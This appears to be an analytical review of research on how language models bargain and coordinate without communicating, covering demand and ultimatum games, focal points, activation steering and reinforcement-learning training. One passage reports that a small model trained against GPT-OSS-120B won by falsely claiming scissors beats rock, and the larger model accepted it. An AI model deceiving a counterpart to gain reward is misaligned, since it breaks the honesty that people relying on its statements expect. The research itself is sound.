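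### A claim about pretraining

Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, cites an earlier study as finding that fairness in models' bargaining "emerges from pretraining", the first stage of training. That study, *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bhattacharya, Svedas and colleagues, 2025), uses a one-shot ultimatum game and an open-ended game based on Nash's theory of bargaining.

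Those two games can show how evenly a finished model divides money, but they can't show by themselves which of the two stages of training its fairness came from. To trace that fairness to pretraining, researchers would need to test the base model in the same games or compare models trained on different text.

Singh mentions no such comparison in the summary, and Singh's own experiments concern a system that recommends settlements to human negotiators. The claim is plausible, since a model learns nearly everything about sharing from pretraining, but it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

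### What models offer when they make the proposal

Recent models' offers in the ultimatum game vary much more than you would expect if every model simply repeated the equal split, the most common division in human text. *How does AI distribute the pie?*, a working paper, reports that some proposers come close to keeping as much as they can, others make offers like those of human players, and a third group offers the other player more than half.

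The offers also changed predictably with the amount at stake and with whether the opponent was a person or an AI. A model that always continued with "half" wouldn't respond to these details, so the habit must at least depend on context.

A related idea is that models will converge on the same strategy as their general reasoning improves. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) challenges this with experiments on frontier models in three bargaining games, including an ultimatum game with several turns. The models settled into different strategies. (Developers' models also differ in the demand game, as a later section describes.)

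Instructions can also change the offers. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game over $10. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could try again, for up to five rounds. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now fairly old.

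When both players had instructions to be fair, they always reached a deal, almost always in the first round and with equal payoffs. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70% and a selfless one to keep at most 30%, but the models were less extreme, even though the strategies they described nearly always matched their roles.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models less likely to behave in extreme ways, but they didn't test this by comparing base models. The models may also have used a milder definition of greed than the researchers did, since the word doesn't specify a percentage.

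Ferraz, Oláh and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, used prompts to give models more or less ruthless personalities. They collected about 400,000 ultimatum game decisions from 17 open-source models and compared them with human data. They attributed the patterns to the prompts and did not take them as evidence that the models have motives of their own.

### Why a generous offer isn't coordination

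An ultimatum offer shows something about how a model tends to divide things, but little about whether it can coordinate. The responder sees the offer before answering, so the players don't have to guess what each other will do.

Suppose a model is the proposer in an ultimatum game and offers 60 dollars out of 100. The other player will probably accept, so the pair collects the whole sum. If the model is equally generous in the demand game, it asks for only 40. If its partner then asks for half, 10 dollars go unclaimed.

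An equal split in the dictator game reveals even less, because there is no other demand to match.

A model that keeps all the money in the dictator game may still coordinate well in the demand game. It could demand exactly 50 because it predicts that its partner will too, which makes 50 the most profitable demand. This combination would be better evidence of tacit coordination than equal splits in both games, which might come from a preference for equality or from habit.

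### Changing fairness inside a model

Researchers can also intervene in a model directly. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, while it played the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens of play money.

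Without intervention, the model began to accept offers once they exceeded about 30 tokens. Fan and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the model's activations when it accepted an offer from those when it rejected one. The probe gave them a direction in the activations that they could add or subtract to raise or lower the smallest offer the model would usually accept. They aimed for thresholds between 30 and 60 tokens, and the model's behaviour shifted accordingly, though with diminishing returns at the extremes.

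Changing the activations changed the decision, which is evidence that they affect it in the finished model. But the experiment can't tell us whether the direction came from stories in the training text or from human feedback. The model also never proposed a division, so the experiment doesn't show whether the intervention would change the share it proposes for itself.

It isn't clear that the direction represents fairness, either. Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers as high in altruism and rejected ones as low. But a completely selfish responder would accept any positive offer, since rejecting it would leave them with nothing. The accepted offers also tended to be larger, so the probe may partly have learned to detect a good offer.

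They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features people can label. The strongest features during the ultimatum game had labels about economic trade-offs, cooperation and competition in game theory, and formal offers and counteroffers. This fits the suspicion that models connect such prompts with what they have read about games. Showing that this connection affects how models divide money would take further interventions.

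### Training the habit away

Further training can override cooperative behaviour. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to increase its own score. The agents practised against copies of themselves.

In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1 point. The players send each other one message, then make their demands at the same time. Before the next round, both see the hands and demands.

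The pair scores highest by giving all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. This earns the pair 100 points a round, or 50 each on average, because each player gets the winning hand equally often. Splitting the coins equally earns only 55 points in total, or 27.5 each.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning told each other the truth about their hands, then both asked for all ten coins and earned 27.5 points each. In a related game with several kinds of item, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of everything, including items that the other player valued more. Agents from all three model families grew greedier in the same way.

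If these agents ever had a habit of asking for half, they lost it. But not all of them started out cooperative in the coin game. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to playing greedily.

Singh cites a similar 2017 result from Mike Lewis and colleagues, who trained agents to negotiate over a set of items. The agents first learned from human dialogues. When the researchers then trained them to maximize their own reward, the outcomes became less symmetrical.

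### Why greed paid in the coin game

The coin game is more forgiving than the Nash demand game, in which both players get nothing if their demands exceed the total available. When the demands in the coin game add up to more than ten coins, the players split the ten coins in proportion to what they asked for. A player who asks for *a* while the partner asks for *b* gets 10*a*/(*a* + *b*) coins.

The table shows how many coins you would get if your partner asked for five.

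| You ask for | Proportional rule | Nash demand game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, asking for more never gets you fewer coins, whatever your partner does, so a selfish player does best in any single round by asking for all ten. If both players do this, each gets five. The greedy agents therefore split the coins equally without either asking for an equal split.

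In the Nash demand game, reinforcement learning would quickly penalize an agent that asked for more than half against a partner who asks for half. If both models started with a strong tendency to ask for half, training on this game might well strengthen it. Piche and colleagues show that training can produce greed when greed is rewarded, but not that training always removes a habit of sharing.

### Training agents to return favours

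Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes account of how an action affects the other player. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected for the agent. The size of this surprise is the action's advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × own recent advantages

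(Here β controls how much the second term counts. The full formula also gives less weight to older rounds.)

Suppose an action leaves the agent 1 point worse off than it expected and its partner 3 points better off. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2 and β is 1, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training makes the generous action more likely. If its recent advantages add up to −2, the total is −7, and training makes the action less likely. The agent therefore learns to help its partner only when its own recent results have been better than expected.

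The table shows average points per round in the coin game. The "cooperative" agents were trained with a simpler method, in which each agent learns to increase the players' combined score.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
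| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Cooperative agents scored almost perfectly with each other, but when they played a greedy partner, the partner took most of the points. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored somewhat lower with each other but lost much less to a greedy partner.

They did this without returning to equal division, asking for nearly all the coins with a winning hand and almost none with a losing one. In the game with several kinds of item, Piche and colleagues' hand-written cooperative player asks for half of an item only when both players value it equally.

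The researchers also trained a small model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. When they trained a new learner against an Advantage Alignment agent instead, the learner couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate.

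The method produced greedy behavior in two of the eight training runs, and an attempt to use it on Olmo, a model from another family, failed completely. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, which two competing companies might not want to share.

### Three tests of habit against reasoning

None of these experiments shows whether a language model asks for half because it has worked out that the players are interchangeable or because it has learned the habit. Three further tests could help distinguish the two explanations.

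To test whether a model splits equally because of symmetry or out of habit, researchers could have it play the same demand game in different languages and cultural settings. The argument from symmetry doesn't depend on where the players live, so a model that relied on it should demand half in every setting. A habit learned from text might vary, since human societies differ in what they usually offer. The players should have identical roles, so that a local custom about roles can't justify an unequal split.

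A change in the model's demands from one language to another would be easier to interpret than a lack of change. If text in every language mostly describes equal splits between friends, a model following habit would demand half in every language, and so would a model following a proof. Telling an English-speaking model that it comes from another culture is a version of the test that is easier to run, but the model might just act out a stereotype.

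The second test would give the demand game to the base and post-trained versions of one model and record the probability of every demand from 0 to 100. If the base model favours 50, the habit came before post-training. If only the post-trained version does, post-training produced the habit or at least brought it out.

A base model may not answer at all unless the prompt is carefully written. Shapira and colleagues had to end their prompts with the beginning of a structured answer. With looser endings, the probability that base models assigned to the allowed answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

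This comparison would show when the habit appears, but a base model could have learned both a stock answer and some ability to reason. Changing the rules would help distinguish the two. Suppose the players read that they are sharing 100 dollars, but that the supplier will honour any two demands totalling 120 or less. Splitting the stated 100 dollars equally gives each player 50, but the largest equal demands the rules allow are 60 each. A model that demands 60 has used the rules, while one that demands 50 is probably repeating a familiar answer or being cautious.

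Researchers could also train small networks only by having them play the game, so they can't pick up the custom from human text. If these agents still learn to split equally, the game and the learning process are enough to produce the habit.

The training set-up can produce equal splits. If one network plays both sides and always makes the same demand, it receives the full amount when it demands 50 or less and nothing when it demands more. It will learn to demand 50 because the set-up forces both players to be identical. A fairer test would train two separate networks and tell each its role, so that they could also settle on 70 and 30.

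There are hints that agents can arrive at equal division without learning it from human text. Singh cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which deep reinforcement learning agents reached nearly symmetrical agreements, at least when the market's rules favoured such agreements. O'Connor describes simulated populations that often reach equal division, also without human text. Even if separately trained networks did the same, language models might still get the equal split from their training text.

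## Whether language models can match choices without talking

Researchers have tested tacit coordination separately from bargaining, using questions where any answer is correct as long as both players give it. Language models agree well above chance on such questions. But they agree nearly as much when nobody tells them to coordinate, and they often fail to agree when no option stands out.

### Measuring agreement

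Aharon and colleagues used the coordination index to compare more than 20 models with people. The index is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. An option chosen by *m* of the *n* players adds *m*(*m* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)] to the index.

Suppose ten players choose among four options, and the options get 7, 2, 1 and 0 votes. You can draw a first and a second player in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. In 7 × 6 = 42 of these, both chose the most popular option, and in 2 × 1 = 2 both chose the runner-up. The index is therefore 44/90, or 0.49.

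An index of 0.49 is good with four options but no better than guessing with two. To compare questions, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, so 0.49 with four options becomes 1.96. On this normalised scale, random guessing scores 1 on average, and a group that agrees completely scores the number of options.

### Questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

The questions came from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments on cognitive hierarchy and team reasoning, which used 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. The options in one Nottingham question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

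Aharon and colleagues gave each question to the models 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. They asked the models to pick an answer, guess another language model's choice, or coordinate with another language model.

The main comparison pools seven open-weight models: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. None is among today's strongest. Together they agreed more than people did under "pick", but the difference shrank under the other two instructions. When told to coordinate, they agreed about as much as people did on the Amsterdam questions and clearly less on the Nottingham ones.

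The table shows the average normalised scores for people and for two of the model families.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

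Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models from different families did. In Nottingham, Llama's average score was higher than people's when coordinating, and Qwen's was about the same as people's. These averages don't support Aharon and colleagues' claim that people still did better than single families there under "guess" and "coordinate". The models' lower overall score in Nottingham may come from mixing the families, or from the GPT-oss models, which the table leaves out.

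Mixing model families can lower the score a lot. If every model in one family answers "Saturday night" and every model in another answers "Friday lunchtime", models from the same family always match, but two models drawn from the mixed group match only about half the time.

The index also treats repeated runs of one model as separate players. With three Llama models and equal numbers of runs, about a third of the random pairs match a model with itself. The family scores therefore mix self-play with cross-play between closely related models, and they probably overstate how well a model would match an unrelated model's choices.

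### What stands out to a model

On some questions, models miss a focal point that people find easily. When asked to choose a time of the week, people who were trying to coordinate overwhelmingly said Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers.

Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People coordinated on money and scored 4.33 out of a possible 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when they were only picking.

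The models also did poorly on questions that call for numerical common sense. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, the only round number that starts with a 2. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. That does single out one year, but few people would notice it, and a different model might not use it.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label each option by what could make it stand out: being unique, lacking a property that all the others had, being central, or being extreme. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B's choices were concentrated on central options, while people drew on a wider range of features. On the Amsterdam questions, the model's choices were more evenly spread.

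These labels are rough, since it isn't obvious what makes a prize or an evening "central". If the preference is real, it should help in the demand game, because 50 is the middle of the range from 0 to 100.

### Longer reasoning and better prompts

Aharon and colleagues tested the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning didn't reliably help them coordinate, and sometimes hurt. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose whichever option came first. Because the researchers shuffled the options, two players who did this could choose different answers.

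The researchers also tried three additions to the prompt. One recommended choosing an option unlike the others, and another explained the four features above and told the model to look for them. Neither of these had much effect overall, but explaining the features lowered both families' scores when they tried to coordinate in Nottingham.

The third addition, the "culture" prompt, worked much better. It told the model that it and its partner both came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and that it should choose what people from there would like. On the question about times of the week, the coordination score rose to 4.74 out of 5, because the models nearly always chose Saturday night. On the Amsterdam questions, Qwen's average when coordinating rose from 1.92 to 2.80.

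Qwen's score in Amsterdam rose even more under "pick", from 1.77 to 2.98, although that version of the prompt mentions no partner, so the higher scores don't mean that the prompt taught the models to think about one. People in Amsterdam scored only 1.12 when picking for themselves, so the model's imitations of their choices were far more uniform than the real ones.

Models that agree with each other may also fail to match people. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario as options. People coordinated on Florida, but when the prompt recommended choosing an unusual option, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models' coordination score was 2.86, against 2.88 for people, but a model that answers "Ontario" gets nothing if its partner answers "Florida".

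Aharon and colleagues measured this mismatch by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, the mixed group's coordination score was 0.87 lower than that of people alone. The culture prompt reduced the gap to 0.49.

They found a similar limit when they asked models to predict where missing hikers were found, using maps of 65 real incidents. The best prompt about prominent places reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It helped more in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5, after seeing where the hiker was found, judged that place to be prominent, reducing the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But a search team can't identify these cases in advance.

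### Five models from different companies

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, directly tested whether models from different developers could match each other's answers. It gave 75 short prompts to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The instructions said that the other players were AI models and that each exact match with another model's answer earned a point. The models had to write their own answers, which is harder than choosing from a list.

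All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five gave "pond" as a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor American town. Agreement on Paris was also strong for "a capital in Europe".

The models coordinated poorly on other prompts. When asked to name an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok". The prompt "A rich man" drew five different replies, including "nothing" and the title of a song. A commenter suspected that the models hadn't understood the task, but the author had read some of their reasoning and thought they had found no obvious answer.

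GPT-5 scored highest, with an average of 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, with 1.64. The five models' scores total 644 points, and each matching pair earned two points, so 322 of the 750 possible pairs matched (43%). The rate of agreement may be a little higher, because answers that differed by one word counted as a miss.

The author had expected a figure above 43%, given that the companies train their models on much of the same text, but 43% is high for open-ended questions. The answers to the number prompt are also a reason for caution about the demand game. All five models said 7, whereas a partner that favours the middle of a range would have said 5, so what stands out among numbers seems to depend on how the question is asked.

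### Shared bias or coordination

A commenter on the post objected that the matches showed shared bias rather than coordination. On this view, the models agreed only because they had learned the same patterns from human text, without taking each other into account.

The author disagreed and quoted Claude's reasoning about the prompt "An island". Claude had described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "schelling point answer", although the term did not appear in the instructions.

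This shows that Claude recognised the kind of problem it was facing, but not that recognising it changed the answer. Claude might have named the same island if someone had simply asked for one.

To help settle this, the author suggested a control that gives the models the same prompts and asks for a very short answer, but leaves out the scoring and the other players. If about 43% of pairs still match, shared habit is enough to explain the result. If only 25% match, the instruction to coordinate accounts for the other 18 points. Each model should answer each prompt many times, since a single answer can vary by chance.

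Nobody seems to have run this control on the forum prompts, but Aharon and colleagues' "pick" instruction serves as the control for their own prompts. Since guessing scores 1, only the excess above 1 reflects agreement beyond chance. For Llama in Amsterdam, that excess was 1.02 under "pick" and 1.24 under "coordinate", so 82% of the agreement beyond chance occurred without a partner. Across the two model families and two sets of questions, the figure ranges from 81% to 87%. For people, it was 14% in Amsterdam and 17% in Nottingham.

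The commenter was mostly right about these models, but both families did improve when asked to coordinate. People gave up varied personal favourites to match a partner, while the models' initial choices were already much more similar and had to change less. The five models in the forum experiment are stronger and come from different companies, so they might rely less on default answers.

Even a large improvement under "coordinate" could have a simple cause. The word might just prompt a model to give a more typical answer, without any thought about who the partner is. A stricter test would keep everything else the same and change only the description of the partner. Asked for a European capital, a model that takes its partner into account might say Paris to another AI model and Oslo to a Norwegian child. (The culture prompt doesn't isolate this, because it changes the model's own role as well.)

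### When no option stands out

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off for Bob to see without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1 point or less.

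The light works perfectly if both players give "on" the same meaning, whether cat or dog, but nothing in the game favours either meaning. If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability *p*, the pair averages 20*p* − 10 points. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so the light is worth using only if *p* is above 75%. Between strangers, *p* should be about 50%.

Frontier models from different developers often used the light anyway, and scored well below 5 on average. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that either meaning was arbitrary, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better by removing the wall.

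The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy, and results got worse. This information should help if a model always finds the same meaning natural, because its copy will too. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Perhaps it chose a meaning for the light only after seeing the animal, and then assumed that its copy would agree.

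Reasoning had mixed effects here too. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini more likely to assume a convention that didn't exist. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

The wording of a game can provide the missing focal point. In a similar game with letters and numbers, models wrote programs to play for them, and the programs matched almost perfectly because they paired A with 1 and C with 2. Alphabetical order was less useful with the cat and dog. Some programs paired "cat" with "on" because they put each first in its pair, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". The alphabetical order of the animals also reverses in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

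Players can also fail to match when there are two focal points. When one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow on it, programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the one that paid more. Either rule works only if both players follow it.

Hayler and colleagues got better results when they told every model, in its prompt, not to rely on a convention if it could be replaced with a different, equivalent one. Models given this principle consistently removed the wall. Failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the principle also made the models too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

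An equal split of 100 dollars passes this test because it stays the same when the players swap shares. The failures with the light are therefore weaker evidence against coordination on half than they might seem. They matter more for divisions where the players must also decide who takes which item.

### When the players also compete

Aharon and colleagues also tested models on the Bargaining Table, a mixed-motive game in which each player would like to take more.

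Each player has a square on a 9-by-9 board, with discs of different values scattered around it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of the disc's value.

One board has five discs worth 12 points in total. If both players assign each disc to whoever is nearer, they get 6 points each. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4 points. There are 32 ways to assign five discs, so two players who assign them at random agree on the whole board once in 32 tries on average.

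The people's choices came from an earlier experiment with university students, so the students couldn't react to the model. The table shows average totals over ten boards, whose discs were worth 104 points altogether.

| First player | First player's points | Human partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
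| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

Aharon and colleagues correctly conclude that the larger model coordinates better, but nearly all the benefit went to its partner. From the totals, you can work out that the smaller model and its partners agreed on discs worth about 61% of the value. The larger model and its partners agreed on about 70%, compared with 64% for two people. Longer reasoning again made little difference.

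Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff lowered its score to 27.3, while telling it to be cooperative raised the score to 29.1. Yet the program that claimed everything earned 37.5 against the same people, so greed could have earned the model more than it did. Claiming everything works because players who clash over a disc on the Bargaining Table lose only a fifth of its value, not the whole sum as in the demand game.

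### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can also share the gains by taking turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game called the battle of the sexes. If both players chose football, the first got 10 points and the second 7. If both chose ballet, the points were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither got anything. The players had ten rounds and could see all earlier choices, but couldn't send messages.

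People often end up alternating between the two options, so the researchers wrote a simple program that did the same. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so it matched the program in only half the rounds. Following the alternation would have raised its own score over ten rounds from 50 points to 85.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on. As an outside observer of the same game, it did so from the third. But it didn't alternate its own choices until they told it to make a prediction before each one. With that instruction, it began to alternate from round five. In a further experiment with 195 people, the version that predicted first also coordinated with them more often.

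These results are old. The journal received the paper in December 2023, and the other models were Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models. Many current models reason before they answer, so they might make such a prediction unprompted.

Newer experiments don't settle whether language models can match choices without talking. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that results in the battle of the sexes varied a lot across models and languages. Llama 4 Maverick's coordination improved only modestly over repeated rounds without communication.

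In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, but these are averages over six games. Only two were versions of the battle of the sexes. Another was matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a low rate there doesn't necessarily mean that either player played badly.

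Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play each other. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy, so their scores don't show how well two of them would coordinate.

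## What models from the same and different developers ask for

Two models win a matching game by giving the same answer, whatever it is, but in the demand game a shared tendency helps them only if it is to ask for about half.

In two studies, many models played the demand game. Potter and colleagues measured how much pairs of open-weight models earned, and Affonso recorded how much models from seven developers asked for.

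### What to count

You can use a record of two players' demands to work out how often the demands fit within the total, how often both players asked for exactly half, and how much went unclaimed when the demands fit. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. The table shows four pairs dividing 100 dollars, where each pair repeats the same demands every time.

| Demands | Do they fit? | Both exactly half? | Unclaimed |
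|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 60 and 40 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 40 and 40 | Yes | No | 20 |
| 60 and 60 | No | No | Both get nothing |

A pair that asks for 40 dollars each scores as well as a pair that asks for 50 each if you count only whether the demands fit within the 100 dollars. A 60–40 pair collects all the money, but it scores the same as a pair that gets nothing if you count only exact halves. A pair whose demands clash nine times out of ten can still have a perfect unclaimed share if it splits the money equally the tenth time.

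Average earnings fall both when players' requests clash and when they leave money unclaimed, so you can't tell from the average which one caused a loss. Suppose each player earns 38 dollars on average. They might both ask for 38 every time, never reaching the equal split and leaving 24 dollars unclaimed. Or they might both ask for 50 in 76% of rounds and earn nothing in the rest because one of them asks for more.

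### Five rounds for a dollar

Potter and colleagues' experiment used 23 post-trained models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families, each from a different developer. Of the 253 pairs of different models, 26 were from the same family and 227 were from different families.

Each pair played at least four separate games of five rounds, with a new dollar to divide in every round. The prompt contained the rules, the goal of maximizing the money the model received, and an instruction to give a one-sentence reason followed by a demand. It gave no information about who the other player was. Two players who always split equally would each earn $2.50 per game.

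In one game that Potter and colleagues print, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium played Google's Gemma 3 1B. Phi demanded 40 cents, explaining that demanding the whole dollar risked a clash. Gemma demanded 50, so both received what they demanded and 10 cents went unclaimed. After seeing each other's choices, Phi raised its demand to 45 cents and Gemma to 75, and both got nothing.

These two models came close to an equal split when they knew nothing about each other, but did worse with more information. This is only one example, but it shows why a total over five rounds can be a poor measure of tacit coordination.

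### Comparing the insides of two models

Potter and colleagues wanted to know whether models that process text alike also do better together. To measure how alike two models were, they gave both the same texts and recorded each model's activations at the end of every text.

Potter and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, which compares how each model relates the texts to one another. You can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the lists of numbers may have different lengths and the same position can mean different things. If both models place two passages about football close together and a passage about tax far away, they get a high score, even if their activations contain different numbers.

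The resulting representational similarity score can range from 0 to 1. Potter and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and averaged the scores. A model therefore scores below 1 even when compared with itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the pairs scored between 0.106 and 0.92, with the highest score coming from Microsoft's Phi-4 compared with itself.

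They then had to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of individual models. Gemma models, for example, generally had low similarity to other models. If they also happened to be bad at the game, pairs with low similarity would earn less even if similarity made no difference. The regression deals with this by giving each model a term of its own:

earnings = α + β × similarity + first model's effect + second model's effect + error

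Here α is what a typical pair would earn at a similarity of 0, and β is how much more it would earn at a similarity of 1. Potter and colleagues repeated the analysis with similarity scores from four sets of texts. The table shows each player's predicted earnings over five rounds.

| Texts used to measure similarity | Earnings at similarity 0 | Earnings at similarity 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
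| Wikipedia passages | $1.47 | $1.91 | 29.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | $1.66 | $1.91 | 15.3% |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | $1.63 | $1.89 | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that test truthfulness) | $1.64 | $1.87 | 13.7% |

The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 21 to 67 cents with Wikipedia passages and 4 to 41 cents with TruthfulQA. These intervals overlap a lot, so the texts may not differ in how well they predict earnings.

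The percentages also overstate the differences between real pairs, since no pair scored 0 or 1 on this measure. From the lowest to the highest similarity observed on the Wikipedia passages, predicted earnings rise 24%, from about $1.52 to $1.87. Potter and colleagues also tried a version of the score that matches each layer with its closest counterpart, so that identical models score 1. With that version, predicted earnings rise only about 13% across the observed range.

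Two players making random demands would earn about 84 cents each over five rounds, so these models did much better than chance. But even at the highest similarity, predicted earnings are only three-quarters of what a pair would get by always splitting equally, so if these models share a default of asking for half, they don't follow it reliably.

### Whether similar demands explain the gain

Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models earn more because they ask for similar amounts. When they added the gap between the two demands to the regression, the effect of similarity barely changed, at 43.5 cents, and the gap had no significant effect of its own. They concluded that similar behaviour does not drive the gain.

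I think this is only weak evidence against the idea that a shared default explains the equal splits, because the gap is a poor measure of such a default.

The gap between two players' requests is zero when both ask for 50 cents, and also when both ask for 60 and get nothing. A 60–40 split has a gap of 20 cents and wastes no money.

The rules also fix each player's earnings once both demands are known, so similarity can raise earnings only by changing what the models ask for. A better control would be the sum of the two demands, or how far each demand was from half. If similarity no longer predicted earnings after controlling for how often both models asked for 50 cents, a shared default would be a good explanation.

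Potter and colleagues' results from a different game support this reading. In their version of the beauty contest, two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 and score more points the closer they are to two-thirds of the average. Players usually score fewer points when their numbers are far apart. When the researchers controlled for this gap, it predicted the scores and similarity no longer did.

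Similar models might also learn from each other more easily. Similarity in the first third of the layers had the strongest link with cooperation, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared basic understanding of words matters. The players read each other's explanations after every round, so understanding them better could help the players adjust. Easier learning can't be the whole explanation if similar pairs also earn more in the first round, before they have read anything from each other.

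The gain doesn't seem to come from pairing strong models with weak ones, since it remained when Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the models' scores on a general knowledge test. But similar models may also share things the researchers couldn't measure, such as training data, so the result doesn't show that making two models more alike would make them earn more.

### Copies and models from the same family

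Potter and colleagues ran another regression to separate similarity from more obvious connections between models. Its variables included whether the two players were the same model, whether they came from the same family, whether they used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces for a model), and how much they differed in size.

Whether the two models were the same, whether they came from the same family, and how much they differed in size each had a statistically significant effect on the score. Similarity had the largest effect, but with the other factors held constant, going from the least to the most similar pair changed the score by only 0.06 standard deviations.

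This regression pools the demand game with the beauty contest, a word-guessing game and a game about contributing to a common pot, so it doesn't show how much more two copies of a model earn than two models from the same family when they divide a dollar. Models from the same family also matched each other's answers more often in the tests of tacit coordination, but a shared answer is only useful for dividing a dollar if it is close to half.

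Models from the same developer aren't always alike, either. Pairs from the same family tended to have higher similarity scores, but the pair with the lowest score was two Gemma models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

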